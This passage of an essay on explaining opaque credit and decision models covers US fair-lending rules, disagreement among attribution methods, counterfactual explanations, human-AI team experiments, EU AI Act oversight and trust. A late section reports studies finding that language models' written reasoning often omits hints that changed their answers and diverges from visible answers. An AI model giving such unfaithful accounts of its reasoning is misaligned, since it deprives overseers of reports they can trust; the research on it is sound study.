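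In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the 2022 circular among them, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the one from 2023. The bureau described the withdrawal as not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*. The withdrawal removed the bureau's explicit warning that an opaque model is no excuse, but lenders still have to give specific reasons because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the circulars interpreted.

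The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, none of them to the notice of reasons. The most important for auditors is the end of the "effects test", under which a lender could break the law with a neutral-looking policy that harmed one group much more than others. The National Consumer Law Center argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the amended rule guts the bureau's enforcement of fair lending. Ending the test also makes opacity matter more, because an auditor who finds that a model refuses one group twice as often as another can no longer rely on the test and may have to show how the model produced the difference.

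That can be difficult, because a model may use harmless-looking data as a stand-in for a characteristic that the lender is not allowed to consider. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as such proxies, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports. In the same month, the advocacy group Better Markets criticised AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The group complained that the guidance ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

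Some states are adding their own rules. From 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state's Department of Law has adopted rules that extend the law to loan servicing and debt collection, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports. Access to the data would have helped Rodríguez, whose form contained a mistake. But it does not show how a model combined the data, so applicants with accurate records still need the reasons for their refusal.

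### Different methods, different reasons

A lender that reconstructs the reasons for a decision can choose from dozens of feature attribution methods. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often these methods give different answers about the same prediction. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Almost always, 22 of them used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. One recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy had made refusal more likely according to one method and less likely according to another.

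Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. Two of them, LIME and KernelSHAP, change the inputs and record the effect on the output. LIME fits a small linear model to the results, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values. The other four start from the gradient, which is how steeply the output rises or falls as each input changes. For each pair of methods, they measured whether the most important features were the same, in the same order and with the same sign.

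One dataset had seven features for each of 4,937 defendants and a label based on their COMPAS score. When a neural network was trained to predict the label, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods disagreed more on the German Credit data, which has 20 features for each loan applicant. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words at the same rank.

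LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on images when both scored patches instead of single pixels, with a rank correlation of about 0.90, where 1 means identical order. The rank correlation between two of the gradient methods, which scored single pixels, was 0.001, or essentially no relationship.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. It appears even in the bank's linear score, where every weight is visible. The plain gradient for each feature is its weight, so late payments rank first (10), followed by income (5), years in the job (2) and debt (0.5). Another of the six methods multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. For the refused applicant, this puts debt and late payments joint first (20 each), ahead of income (15) and years in the job (8). Both rankings are correct, although debt moves from last to joint first. The plain gradient also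 depends on the units, since the weight for income would drop to 0.005 if the bank measured income in euros instead of thousands of euros.

Two conflicting explanations can therefore both be true. But a notice of refusal has room for only about four reasons, and its reader does not know which question the lender's method answered. Specialists were often unsure too. Krishna and colleagues showed about 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which one they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

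*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that different explanation methods agree more. It treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can adjust, and takes no position on whether the explanations are good. Agreement would make a bank's notices more consistent, but the methods can agree and still all leave out something an applicant needs to know, such as that two features matter only in combination.

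### When the bank chooses the explanation

Disagreement between explanation methods matters most when the person giving the explanation has something to lose. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative from adversarial settings. Developers looking for faults in their own model want the most informative explanation, and several different ones may help them. A bank that has refused a loan has a reason to prefer an explanation that the applicant cannot use against it.

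Bordt and colleagues argue that such a bank can choose its explanation without lying or tampering with software. It has at least four choices, one of which is the explanation method. They applied four methods to one person's prediction from a boosted tree ensemble with 12 inputs. One method attributed a large share of the prediction to the first input, while another ranked the ninth as most important. Another choice is the method's settings, such as how far LIME moves the inputs.

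The bank also chooses the model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest gave the same prediction for 94 per cent of cases, but their Shapley values could differ considerably even where the predictions matched. In another test, the Shapley values of a classifier that was 96 per cent accurate were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. The bank chooses the reference data too. In a small artificial example with two groups of people, using everyone's data as the reference instead of one group's moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other. The choice of comparison group had a similar effect on the bank's linear score, but the applicant could redo that sum.

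Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision, so a court cannot ask whether the bank gave the right one. This may overstate the problem. Even if a model has no unique "main reason", many statements about it are still plainly true or false, such as the claim that it would have approved the same applicant with one fewer late payment. The experiments, which used small public datasets, also show only that a lender could pick explanations to suit itself, not that any bank does.

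Regulators could prescribe one explanation method, with fixed settings and reference data. That would stop a bank from choosing a new method after each refusal, but the prescribed method would be a convention, and the bank could still choose among equally accurate models. Bordt and colleagues prefer to have examiners test the model directly. An examiner must be able to run the model to check whether an explanation fits it. With that access, the examiner can test whether the model treats men and women differently and no longer needs the bank's explanations.

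This argument is convincing for auditors, but less so for an applicant, who usually cannot run the model and wants to know why one application was refused.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant what would have changed the outcome, for example "with this much more income you would have been accepted". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in 2017 as a way to help people understand, contest and alter decisions without opening the black box. If x is the applicant's data and f is the model, the task is to find the nearest alternative x′ that gets a different result:

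make d(x, x′) as small as possible, subject to f(x′) = "approve"

Here d is the distance between the two sets of data. The method works for any model and avoids much of the argument about how to divide credit, because anyone who can run the model can check the answer. It is also close to what the Court of Justice suggested might be enough in CK's case.

The linear score yields several such answers for the refused applicant. A monthly income of 4,400 instead of 3,000 would have been enough. So would spending 26 per cent of income on debt instead of 40, having one fewer late payment, or having three and a half more years in the job. Which of these is nearest depends on how the bank compares an extra 1,400 of monthly income with three and a half more years in the job, and the data do not determine that.

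Complicated models with many features allow far more explanations of a decision. Bordt and colleagues found over 100 counterfactual explanations for each person in the German Credit data with a common black-box model. An adversarial bank could pick whichever was least likely to cause trouble. Suppose its model would have approved an applicant with either a higher income or a different birthplace. The bank could truthfully mention only the income, and nobody would find the discrimination without asking about the birthplace.

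Counterfactuals can also be poor advice, because in practice features change together. The applicant pays 1,200 a month on debts. A pay rise would also lower the share of income that goes on debts, to 27 per cent at an income of 4,400, so an income of about 3,700 would be enough for approval. But if the applicant had to change jobs to earn 4,400, their years in the job would fall to zero and their score would be about 38, which is still a refusal. The original statement described the model correctly but gave the applicant the wrong advice. A bank can improve the advice by modelling how the features affect one another, but this requires knowledge that the credit model does not contain.

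Advice based on a counterfactual may also stop working when the model changes. An applicant who spends a year reducing debts may find that the bank has replaced its model in the meantime. Bordt and colleagues used a boosted tree ensemble to generate counterfactuals for a typical person in the German Credit data, and fewer than half also worked for a logistic regression model that had made the same decision. For some models, no simple counterfactual exists. On a breast cancer dataset, many changes to a single feature would alter a linear model's prediction, but no such change existed for a random forest with a similar error rate.

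Even so, a counterfactual is probably the most useful thing a bank with an opaque model can give a refused applicant, especially if the applicant can choose which features to ask about. The applicant can learn from it what would have changed the decision, but not whether the rule behind the decision is fair.

### Are human decision-makers any less opaque?

Loan officers and judges cannot inspect their own brains, and the reasons they give may be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had shoppers choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have affected them. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that people apply a double standard when they accept such reasons from officials but demand a full account from algorithms.

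The objection is strong against anyone who wants to trace every step of a model's calculation, since nobody asks this of a judge. It is weaker against the demand for reasons, which people do expect judges to give.

Bordt and colleagues point out that we trust a human expert's explanations partly because we can question the expert, consult others and see over time whether the explanations hold up. An expert who gives false reasons risks losing that trust. An applicant refused a loan by an algorithm usually gets one explanation and no chance to discuss it, so the bank risks little if the explanation is misleading. A loan officer who says "two late payments are too many" has also stated a rule, and colleagues will notice if the next applicant with two late payments gets a loan. A list of attributions does not commit the bank to any rule that could be checked against its next decision.

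A biased model can also affect more people than a biased official. If one loan officer dislikes applicants from a certain district, they can try another officer or another bank. A model with the same fault applies it to every applicant, and several banks may buy the same model. Bordt and colleagues cite the European Commission's concern about hidden bias in large systems, with the example of an algorithm that decides tens of thousands of university admissions. This is a reason to check such a model more carefully than any single official, though it does not show that models are more biased than the officials they replace.

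In one respect, models are much easier to examine than people. An auditor can give a model the same application twice, changing only the birthplace, compare the results, and repeat this for 10,000 applicants. This wouldn't work with a loan officer, who will remember the first application and may behave differently when watched. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that algorithms could therefore make discrimination easier to detect, provided the law requires companies to keep the necessary records and open them to inspection. A bank that defends its black box on the grounds that human judgement is also opaque gives up this advantage if it refuses to let auditors run the model.

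## Interaction: working with a model whose reasons are hidden

A loan officer can follow or overrule a refusal from the bank's model. If the model keeps making the same kind of mistake, a developer can try to correct it. People may also learn about lending from a model that predicts better than they do. Opacity makes all of this harder, because the officer cannot see when the model is wrong, the developer cannot see what to change, and people trying to learn from the model see its answers but not the rule that produced them.

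Suppose the officer learns that the refused applicant's two late payments were the bank's fault. In the linear score, the late payments lowered the total by 20 points, so the officer adds these back, gets 53 and approves the loan. With the network or the forest, the officer has no points to add back, but could rerun the model with no late payments and see whether the result changes. Rerunning the model doesn't work for facts that match no input, such as news that the applicant's employer is about to close. A model with hundreds of features may already reflect that risk through the applicant's industry and district, so the officer cannot tell whether adjusting for the news would count the risk twice.

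### The arithmetic of overruling

Suppose the officer alone is right about 80 per cent of applicants and the model about 85 per cent, and their errors are independent. For 1,000 applicants, this gives:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer right | 680 | 120 | 800 |
| Officer wrong | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

At least one of them is right about 970 applicants, or 97 per cent. They disagree about 290, and the model is right about 170 of these. Let s be the share of the 120 model errors that the officer overrules, and f the share of the 170 correct predictions that the officer overrules by mistake. The number of correct final decisions is then

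680 + 120s + 170(1 − f)

An officer who always follows the model gets 850 cases right, and one who tosses a coin whenever they disagree gets 825. To reach 970, the officer must overrule the model in every disagreement where it is wrong and in none where it is right. To beat the model alone, the share of disagreements in which the officer wrongly overrules it when it is right (f) has to stay below about 0.7 times the share in which the officer correctly overrules it when it is wrong (s).

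Suppose an explanation only makes the officer more compliant, so that s and f both fall by 10 percentage points. The officer catches 12 fewer mistakes but also wrongly overrides 17 fewer correct predictions. Accuracy rises slightly, although the officer has become no better at recognising mistakes. An experiment therefore has to report separately what people do when the model is wrong, because compliance alone could raise overall accuracy.

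Independence is also a generous assumption, because some applicants are hard for everyone to judge. If the officer were wrong every time the model was, the ceiling would be 85 per cent instead of 97.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and only some people could see its weights, but everyone saw the same predictions. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its weights hidden, even though following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

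The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added 350,000 dollars for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see this weight corrected the prediction less than people who could not. The result held in a second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices. In a later experiment, the difference almost disappeared when participants saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the weights had distracted people from the apartment. The model was linear in every condition, so the experiments tested the effect of hiding readable weights. They are weaker evidence about deep networks, whose weights people could not interpret even if they saw them.

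Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies had mostly used models far more accurate than the people they helped. Explanations made those teams more accurate, but the model alone would have done better. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and models were about equally good, such as judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative.

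| Who decided | Accuracy on beer reviews |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| Model alone | 84% |
| People shown the model's answer and its confidence | 89% |
| The same, with the most influential words highlighted | 88% |

If the person's and the model's errors had been independent, about 97 per cent of the reviews would have been judged correctly by at least one of them. The teams closed less than half the gap between the model's accuracy and that ceiling, and highlighting the words did not narrow it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether or not it was correct. But when the model was wrong about a book review, people shown an explanation did better than those who were not. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this was because most people could see those mistakes themselves.

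Doctors did not do much better with explanations. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73.0 per cent accurate. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. With explanations the drop was 9.1 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the explanations showed the bias by highlighting irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

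A wider survey, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Showing people an explanation or the model's confidence made no significant difference.

Whether the person or the model was more accurate alone mattered far more. The combination beat both partners when people were more accurate than the model, and did worse than the model alone when people were less accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. The ceilings below assume independent errors.

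| Task | People alone | Model alone | Together | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, overruling a model depends more on having good reasons of one's own than on seeing the model's.

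### What newer experiments change

Most of these experiments used older models that could not explain their outputs in sentences. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the survey for generative AI, covering 420 papers and using AI agents to search the literature and extract data. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. Where experiments also measured the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. These results give no sign that the shortfall is disappearing. That had seemed possible because, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) pointed out, the earlier survey found no overall shortfall in its studies from 2022 and 2023.

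One change was that explanations were now associated with larger gains over people working alone. This comparison is exploratory because studies that include explanations may differ in other ways. It also doesn't show that explanations help people find mistakes, because following a usually correct AI more often would produce the same gain.

Written explanations can lead people to follow a model's advice more often without helping them spot its mistakes. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the prices in used-car listings were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75 per cent of the time. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. The share of wrong advice that they overruled went from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Overall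 accuracy rose by about three percentage points, entirely because people followed the AI more often. Even the best group was right only 66.9 per cent of the time, so every group would have done better on average by always accepting the advice.

Mishra and colleagues also gave some people two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one based on the technical details. People followed the overall advice more when the two verdicts agreed, although the experiment's design meant that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. When the verdicts conflicted, people's decisions hardly changed.

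*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. In the study, 101 radiologists were given 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The paper concludes that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors.

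The detailed figures support this only weakly. Asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning also raised the accuracy of its diagnoses from 75 to 80 per cent. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect, though this also removed many of the cases where it could have mattered. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 25 to 31 per cent for those who saw the plain answer. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses followed a wrong first choice far more often, in 63 to 80 per cent of cases.

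Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images (*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 2026). Feature attribution more often improved clinicians' opinion of a system, while its effect on their decisions was less clear. Explanations that showed similar cases or named medical concepts did better in several studies, but this evidence is fragile. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found that clinicians' existing attitudes and the correctness of the AI's advice had more consistent effects than explainability.

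### Over-reliance and how to reduce it

Over-reliance means following a model when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found under-reliance to be more common. In the used-car experiment, people rejected correct advice in 20.8 per cent of all decisions and followed wrong advice in 15.3 per cent. But wrong advice was much rarer than correct advice, and people followed it about 61 per cent of the time.

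Over-reliance can be severe even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

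Explanations can add to the problem by making an answer feel well supported. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes research in which longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations reported relying on it more, and those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. These are only correlations, and people who already distrusted the AI may have gone looking for evidence. Seeing mistakes has a clearer effect. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that people used an AI tool less after seeing more errors. Whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference, so people apparently became wary of the tool in general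 instead of learning where it failed.

Making people think before they see a model's advice can reduce over-reliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several such "cognitive forcing" designs, including one in which people had to decide for themselves first. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people liked the most effective ones least. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also had people estimate every price before they saw the model. Those who could see the model's weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments.

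Another design shows people the case against the model's answer. Bansal and colleagues had the AI highlight evidence for its answer when its confidence was high, and for both its answer and the alternative when its confidence was low. People agreed less often with the low-confidence answers, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. Doubting the model's answer doesn't improve accuracy if the person can't work out the right one.

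A bank could also divide the work instead of having officers check everything. Suppose the model is right about 95 per cent of the 700 applicants it is most confident about, but only about 185 of the other 300. If officers decide those 300 themselves and are right about 80 per cent of them, the total is 665 + 240 = 905 correct decisions, compared with 850 for the model alone. Nobody needs to know the model's reasons, but its confidence has to be a good guide to its accuracy, and officers may find the uncertain cases harder than average. In their 2026 survey, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this comparison too was exploratory.

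### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

Human oversight under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that remain despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains.

Suppliers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies and interpret the output correctly. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. They must be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that postponing the high-risk rules did not change the oversight duties. Like Article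 13, these duties will apply to credit scoring from December 2027.

Article 14 does not require suppliers to explain every prediction, which seems sensible given the experiments. Its reliance on awareness of automation bias is harder to defend, because an officer may understand the bias and still have no way to recognise the 15 per cent of predictions that are wrong. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the Act's focus on suppliers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. At a bank, the context might include a target of 60 decisions a day, or a manager who asks for a written justification only when an officer overrules the model. A bank could test its oversight by planting known errors among the model's predictions and counting how many its officers catch.

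### Correcting a model

To correct a model, people need to know which part of it caused the mistake and be able to change that part without spoiling the rest. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) presents a system built for this. In explanatory debugging, the system shows users why it made a prediction, and users correct the system by editing that explanation.

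Their prototype sorted messages about hockey and baseball into two folders. It used a naive Bayes classifier, which compares how often each word occurs in the two kinds of message and combines the evidence from all the words:

score = log(P(hockey) / P(baseball)) + Σ log(P(word | hockey) / P(word | baseball))

The sum runs over the words in the message, and a message with a positive score goes to the hockey folder. Suppose that, in the few training messages, "Toronto" occurs eight times as often in hockey messages as in baseball ones. Each mention adds log 8, or about 2.1, to the score, so a message about Toronto's baseball team may go to the wrong folder. The prototype displayed each word's importance as a bar, and a user could shorten the bar for "Toronto" and immediately see how the predictions changed. In a conventional system, the user can only move the message to the right folder and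 hope that enough examples like it will eventually reduce the word's weight.

Kulesza and colleagues compared the prototype with a version that let people correct only the labels. People who could see and edit the explanations understood the system 52 per cent better and corrected its mistakes up to twice as quickly. This was possible because the classifier is a linear score, with a single weight to correct for each word. Doctors could repair a model of pneumonia risk for much the same reason. In a deep network, a feature attribution might show that "Toronto" pushed one message towards hockey, but the attribution is not part of the network, so editing it does not change the network's predictions. Developers usually have to retrain the network on corrected examples, which may change its answers elsewhere.

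Some methods partly solve this problem. Anthropic's researchers changed how a language model behaved by subtracting one direction from its internal values, as described earlier, but they had to know beforehand what to look for. Developers can also train a network to predict concepts that people understand, such as "unstable income", and base its decision on them. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which showing people such concepts made them agree with the model more without making them more accurate. Their agreement depended on how well the model performed only when they could change the concepts. This suggests that an explanation is more useful when people can act on it, which is also the idea behind explanatory debugging.

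### Learning from a model

A model that outperforms people may have found patterns they have missed, but people cannot learn these patterns from its answers alone. For example, someone who sees only that the model rejected an applicant cannot tell which of many possible rules to apply to the next applicant.

Chess offers an unusually clear test because programs play far better than any human. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract concepts from its network and teach them to four top grandmasters.

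They began with positions in which AlphaZero chose one line of play over another. They then looked for a direction in the network's internal values along which positions in the chosen line scored higher than those in the rejected one. They kept the direction sparse, so that it used as few of the network's units as possible. The work on superposition also treats a concept as a direction, but here nobody had to name the concept.

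Many of the resulting directions were useless for teaching, so the researchers filtered them. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, then checked whether it chose better moves in other positions involving the same concept. If a network could not learn the concept from examples, they had little reason to expect that a person could. They also discarded concepts that human games already captured about as well as AlphaZero's games did.

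The grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. The experiment had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or easier puzzles. The grandmasters were also among the people best able to find a pattern in a handful of examples. Still, the experiment suggests that people can learn from an opaque network without understanding how it works or having words for what it has learned.

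*Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. In the experiments, physicians saw how the AI classified patients and what happened when those patients did or did not receive a treatment. A doctor who trusts a faulty model may therefore keep believing it even after the results show that it is wrong.

People can also learn a model's strengths and weaknesses without seeing how it works. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites research in which teams did better when people had an accurate idea of these, even though the AI was no more accurate. A loan officer could learn from past results that the forest does badly with self-employed applicants, and overrule it more readily for them, without knowing why it does badly.

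### Asking a language model for its reasons

With a large language model, the officer can ask why it recommended a refusal. The reply will be in plain language, and the officer can ask follow-up questions, which a list of Shapley values doesn't allow. Many models also write out step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer. But the model generates its replies and reasoning in much the same way as any other text, and they may leave out what changed the answer.

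Researchers often use hints to test whether a model's stated reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) first recorded a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then asked the question again with an added sentence attributing a different answer to a Stanford professor. If the model switched to the professor's answer, the hint had probably caused the change, and the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint.

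A model's written reasoning often omits hints that the model used. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning included the hints it had used in only 25 per cent of cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites another study in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though that study tested only one type of hint.

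Some models produce a long private reasoning text and a shorter answer for the user, and the two may differ. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight models gave the wrong answer suggested by a hint. The reasoning and the visible answer diverged in 55.4 per cent of these cases, ranging from 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash. A bank that showed its officers only the visible answer could withhold relevant information without meaning to. However, the study counted every case in which the wrong answer matched the hint, even though some models would have given that answer without it.

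*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives a more general definition. Reasoning is faithful if everything in the question that affects the answer does so through the written reasoning. In the hint experiments, some of the hint's influence bypasses the text. Researchers can test for this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake into it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on that part of the text.

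*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same question. The reasoning behind opposite answers was 96 per cent as similar as the reasoning behind matching ones. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed significantly along with its answer. A reader could not have used the text to work out why the answer changed. The reasoning was not necessarily false, since a person can also list the same arguments twice and reach different conclusions.

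Researchers disagree about how much an omitted hint proves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An account can leave out one influence and still correctly describe others. *Thought Branches* (2025) notes that a hint might work in several ways, for example by leading the model into reasoning it would otherwise reject, or by introducing a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. To distinguish these possibilities, the paper regenerates the reasoning from different points and measures how the answers change.

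An omission in a model's explanation can mislead the loan officer as much as a false statement. Suppose a language model recommends refusing an application because of high debt and late payments. Both facts are correct and are sensible reasons to refuse a loan, so the officer has no cause for suspicion. If the applicant's address actually decided the recommendation, asking the model again may only produce more detail about the debts. The officer would learn more from the auditor's test of changing one input, here the address, provided they run each version several times.

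## Trust: judging whether an inference can be relied on

People often say that explanations build trust in a model. They may mean that explanations make users feel more confident in the model, or that explanations help users judge whether it deserves their confidence. Making users feel confident is fairly easy, but harmful if the model is bad.

### Trust and warranted trust

Lipton's objection that an accurate model deserves trust without an explanation applies only to trust in the model's performance. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* also considers other meanings of trust. People may feel more at ease with a model they understand, even if understanding it serves no obvious purpose. They may also trust a model with one goal but not another. For example, a police force might trust a model to forecast crime accurately, but not to account for racial bias in the records it learned from.

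Trust can also mean being comfortable with handing over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong, as well as how many. The bank loses nothing by letting its model decide alone if the model is wrong only about applicants whom the loan officer would also misjudge. But if the model is wrong about applicants the officer finds easy to judge, the bank may still want to keep the officer, even when the model is more accurate overall.

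Jacovi and colleagues gave more exact definitions in 2021. In their account, people trust a model to do something specific, called a contract, such as classifying scans correctly at a particular hospital or treating men and women alike. A model is trustworthy for a contract if it can keep that contract. A person's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that the trust would change if the model's ability to keep the contract changed. A doctor who trusts a model because the software looks professional has unwarranted trust, even if the model is excellent, because the doctor would trust a bad model in the same software just as much.

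By this standard, a useful explanation lowers people's trust in bad models and maintains or raises their trust in good ones, so an explanation that raises trust in every model fails. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, also recommends matching trust to what a system can do instead of maximising it, and gives one accident as an example of too much trust and another as an example of too little. The pilots of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 kept relying on the autopilot after an altimeter had failed. The captain of the cruise ship Costa Concordia departed from the computer's route and hit a reef.

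Explanations can create unwarranted trust. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes an experiment with a biased model that predicted whether candidates would pass the bar exam. Participants judged eight candidates using explanations that contained one of three levels of "trust junk", or persuasive padding. As the title indicates, the padding led participants to support the model without justification.

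### Why a high test score can mislead

Suppose a hospital trains a model on scans from equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. Staff place a small marker on scans taken with the portable scanner, which they mostly use at the bedsides of very ill patients, so the marker appears on 90 per cent of scans from sick patients and 10 per cent of those from healthy patients. A second hospital uses the marker on half the scans in each group. The table shows how the rule "marker means sick" would perform on 2,000 scans from each hospital.

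| Patients | Scans with marker | Scans without marker | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital, sick | 900 | 100 | 900 |
| First hospital, healthy | 100 | 900 | 900 |
| Second hospital, sick | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Second hospital, healthy | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The rule classifies 90 per cent of the scans correctly at the first hospital but only 50 per cent at the second, which is no better than chance. A model that based its predictions on the patients' lungs and was right 85 per cent of the time at both hospitals would score lower than the rule on the first hospital's test set. A developer who chose by test accuracy would therefore pick the rule, even though it is useless at the second hospital.

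Testing the model on held-back scans does not reveal the problem, because those scans carry the marker as often as the training scans do. A larger test set from the same hospital would only measure the 90 per cent figure more precisely. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test data often share the misleading patterns of the training data, so average accuracy overstates how well a model will generalise.

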